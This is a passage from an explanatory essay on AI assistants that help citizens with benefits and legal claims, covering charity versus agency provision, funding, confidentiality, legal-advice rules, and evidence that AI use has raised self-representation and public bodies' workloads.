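| Advice charity | Yes | Only what the client can obtain | Unstable funding and limits on legal work |

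An AI assistant that works for the citizen would fit the National Taxpayer Advocate's duty to assist taxpayers, and her staff can look up a taxpayer's account. But her office already uses AI agents that the IRS introduced, and people might hesitate to confide in an assistant that runs on the agency's systems. A legal aid office or charity can promise more distance from the IRS.

### Money, secrecy and legal advice

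Independence from government does not provide the money for software. *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (LawSites, 2025) reports that 74% of US legal aid organisations in a 2025 survey used AI, about twice the rate among lawyers generally. A legal software company helped run the survey, and "using AI" can mean that one employee uses a chatbot. AdviceUK says smaller British charities often cannot afford the tools, training and safeguards. Grants tend to cover building a tool better than running it for ten years, which is one reason Lone Star is moving its chatbots to its own servers. It expects to depend less on suppliers who charge by use and to have more control over clients' data.

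Confidentiality matters because people tell a legal aid chatbot things they would not tell the government. Porcaro argues in Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) that these tools should protect users' data from commercial use and from government subpoenas. Owning the servers helps a charity prevent commercial use, but a court can still order it to hand over its records. The charity could reduce that risk by giving the client the only full copy of a conversation.

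US states generally allow only lawyers to give legal advice, so organisations describe their chatbots as providing legal "information". Porcaro says users of a legal aid service expect more than that. His students audited a chatbot that Nevada's courts offer to people without lawyers in family cases. They rated 46% of its answers in 1,462 sessions helpful and actionable, and 1% (about 15 sessions) harmful. Someone who loses a custody hearing because of one of those 15 may have no clear way to claim compensation. *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025) suggests voluntary certification for legal aid chatbots and "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators relax some rules during a supervised trial. England is more permissive about general legal advice, but regulates advice on debt and immigration.

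A charity's assistant also has less information than the agency. It can explain the Pension Credit rules to the widow, but it cannot see whether the agency has her correct address or has lost a form. Agencies could let advisers view a client's claim with her consent. The law should then stop an agency from withdrawing that access because the charity has become a nuisance.

A citizen's assistant is also not fully independent of the state's. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reported that the government incubator that worked on Caddy also planned to pilot it in several departments. One of Caddy's two original sources is GOV.UK, the government's website. If GOV.UK omitted the exceptions to the threshold, the widow would have to rely on Citizens Advice's own pages or on a supervisor noticing the omission. Using a different company's model would offer only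 limited protection, because models often make the same errors. The charity's own sources and advisers probably contribute more to its independence than its choice of model.

### A fairer contest or a heavier load

Supporters of citizen-side AI argue that complicated procedures have long kept people from claiming what they are legally entitled to. Critics reply that people can now write a letter in minutes that takes an agency hours to answer, so agencies will automate their replies. Most of the evidence concerns people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

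The best figures come from US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that plaintiffs had no lawyer in 11.3% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and in 16.9% afterwards. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), who work for an AI company, compared such cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts. By 2025 self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7 after they allowed for earlier trends. Neither study measured who used AI.

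Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the text of complaints. Plaintiffs whose complaints had these signs were more likely to be first-time filers, which counts against the idea that a few serial litigants are responsible. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs won no more often. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so the higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made their complaints worse.

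Both sides could be right. Suppose AI increased complaints from 100 to 150 and raised the overall dismissal rate from 53.6% to 61.1%. About 58 complaints would survive instead of 46, but the court would have to dismiss about 92 instead of 54.

Citizens' use of AI has added to the workload of some public offices. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and that some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. They found no evidence that these claimants' chances had improved. In Britain, a caseworker for one member of parliament estimates that about half the office's email now involves AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026).

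Agencies have begun to automate in response, though less than critics fear. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and nearly all of these tools handle a single step, such as detecting forged medical certificates. The researchers judge the strain so far to be moderate. A less obvious risk is that ministers might narrow eligibility if AI helped everyone like the widow to claim, because Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. Parliament would at least have to make that choice openly, whereas the present savings come partly from people not knowing the rules.

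An assistant backed by an adviser could ease the conflict. The adviser can cut a 40-page letter to one page, and tell a client that a claim is hopeless before the agency has to. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* reports that some clients now disbelieve advisers who contradict a chatbot. But in AdviceUK's poll, 47% said they would follow an independent advice service if it disagreed with an AI tool, and only 12% said they would follow the tool.

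To test whether this works, a charity with more callers than it can help could randomly assign them to either an adviser with an AI assistant or its usual service. Researchers would record how much benefit each group received and how many minutes the agency's staff spent on each claim.
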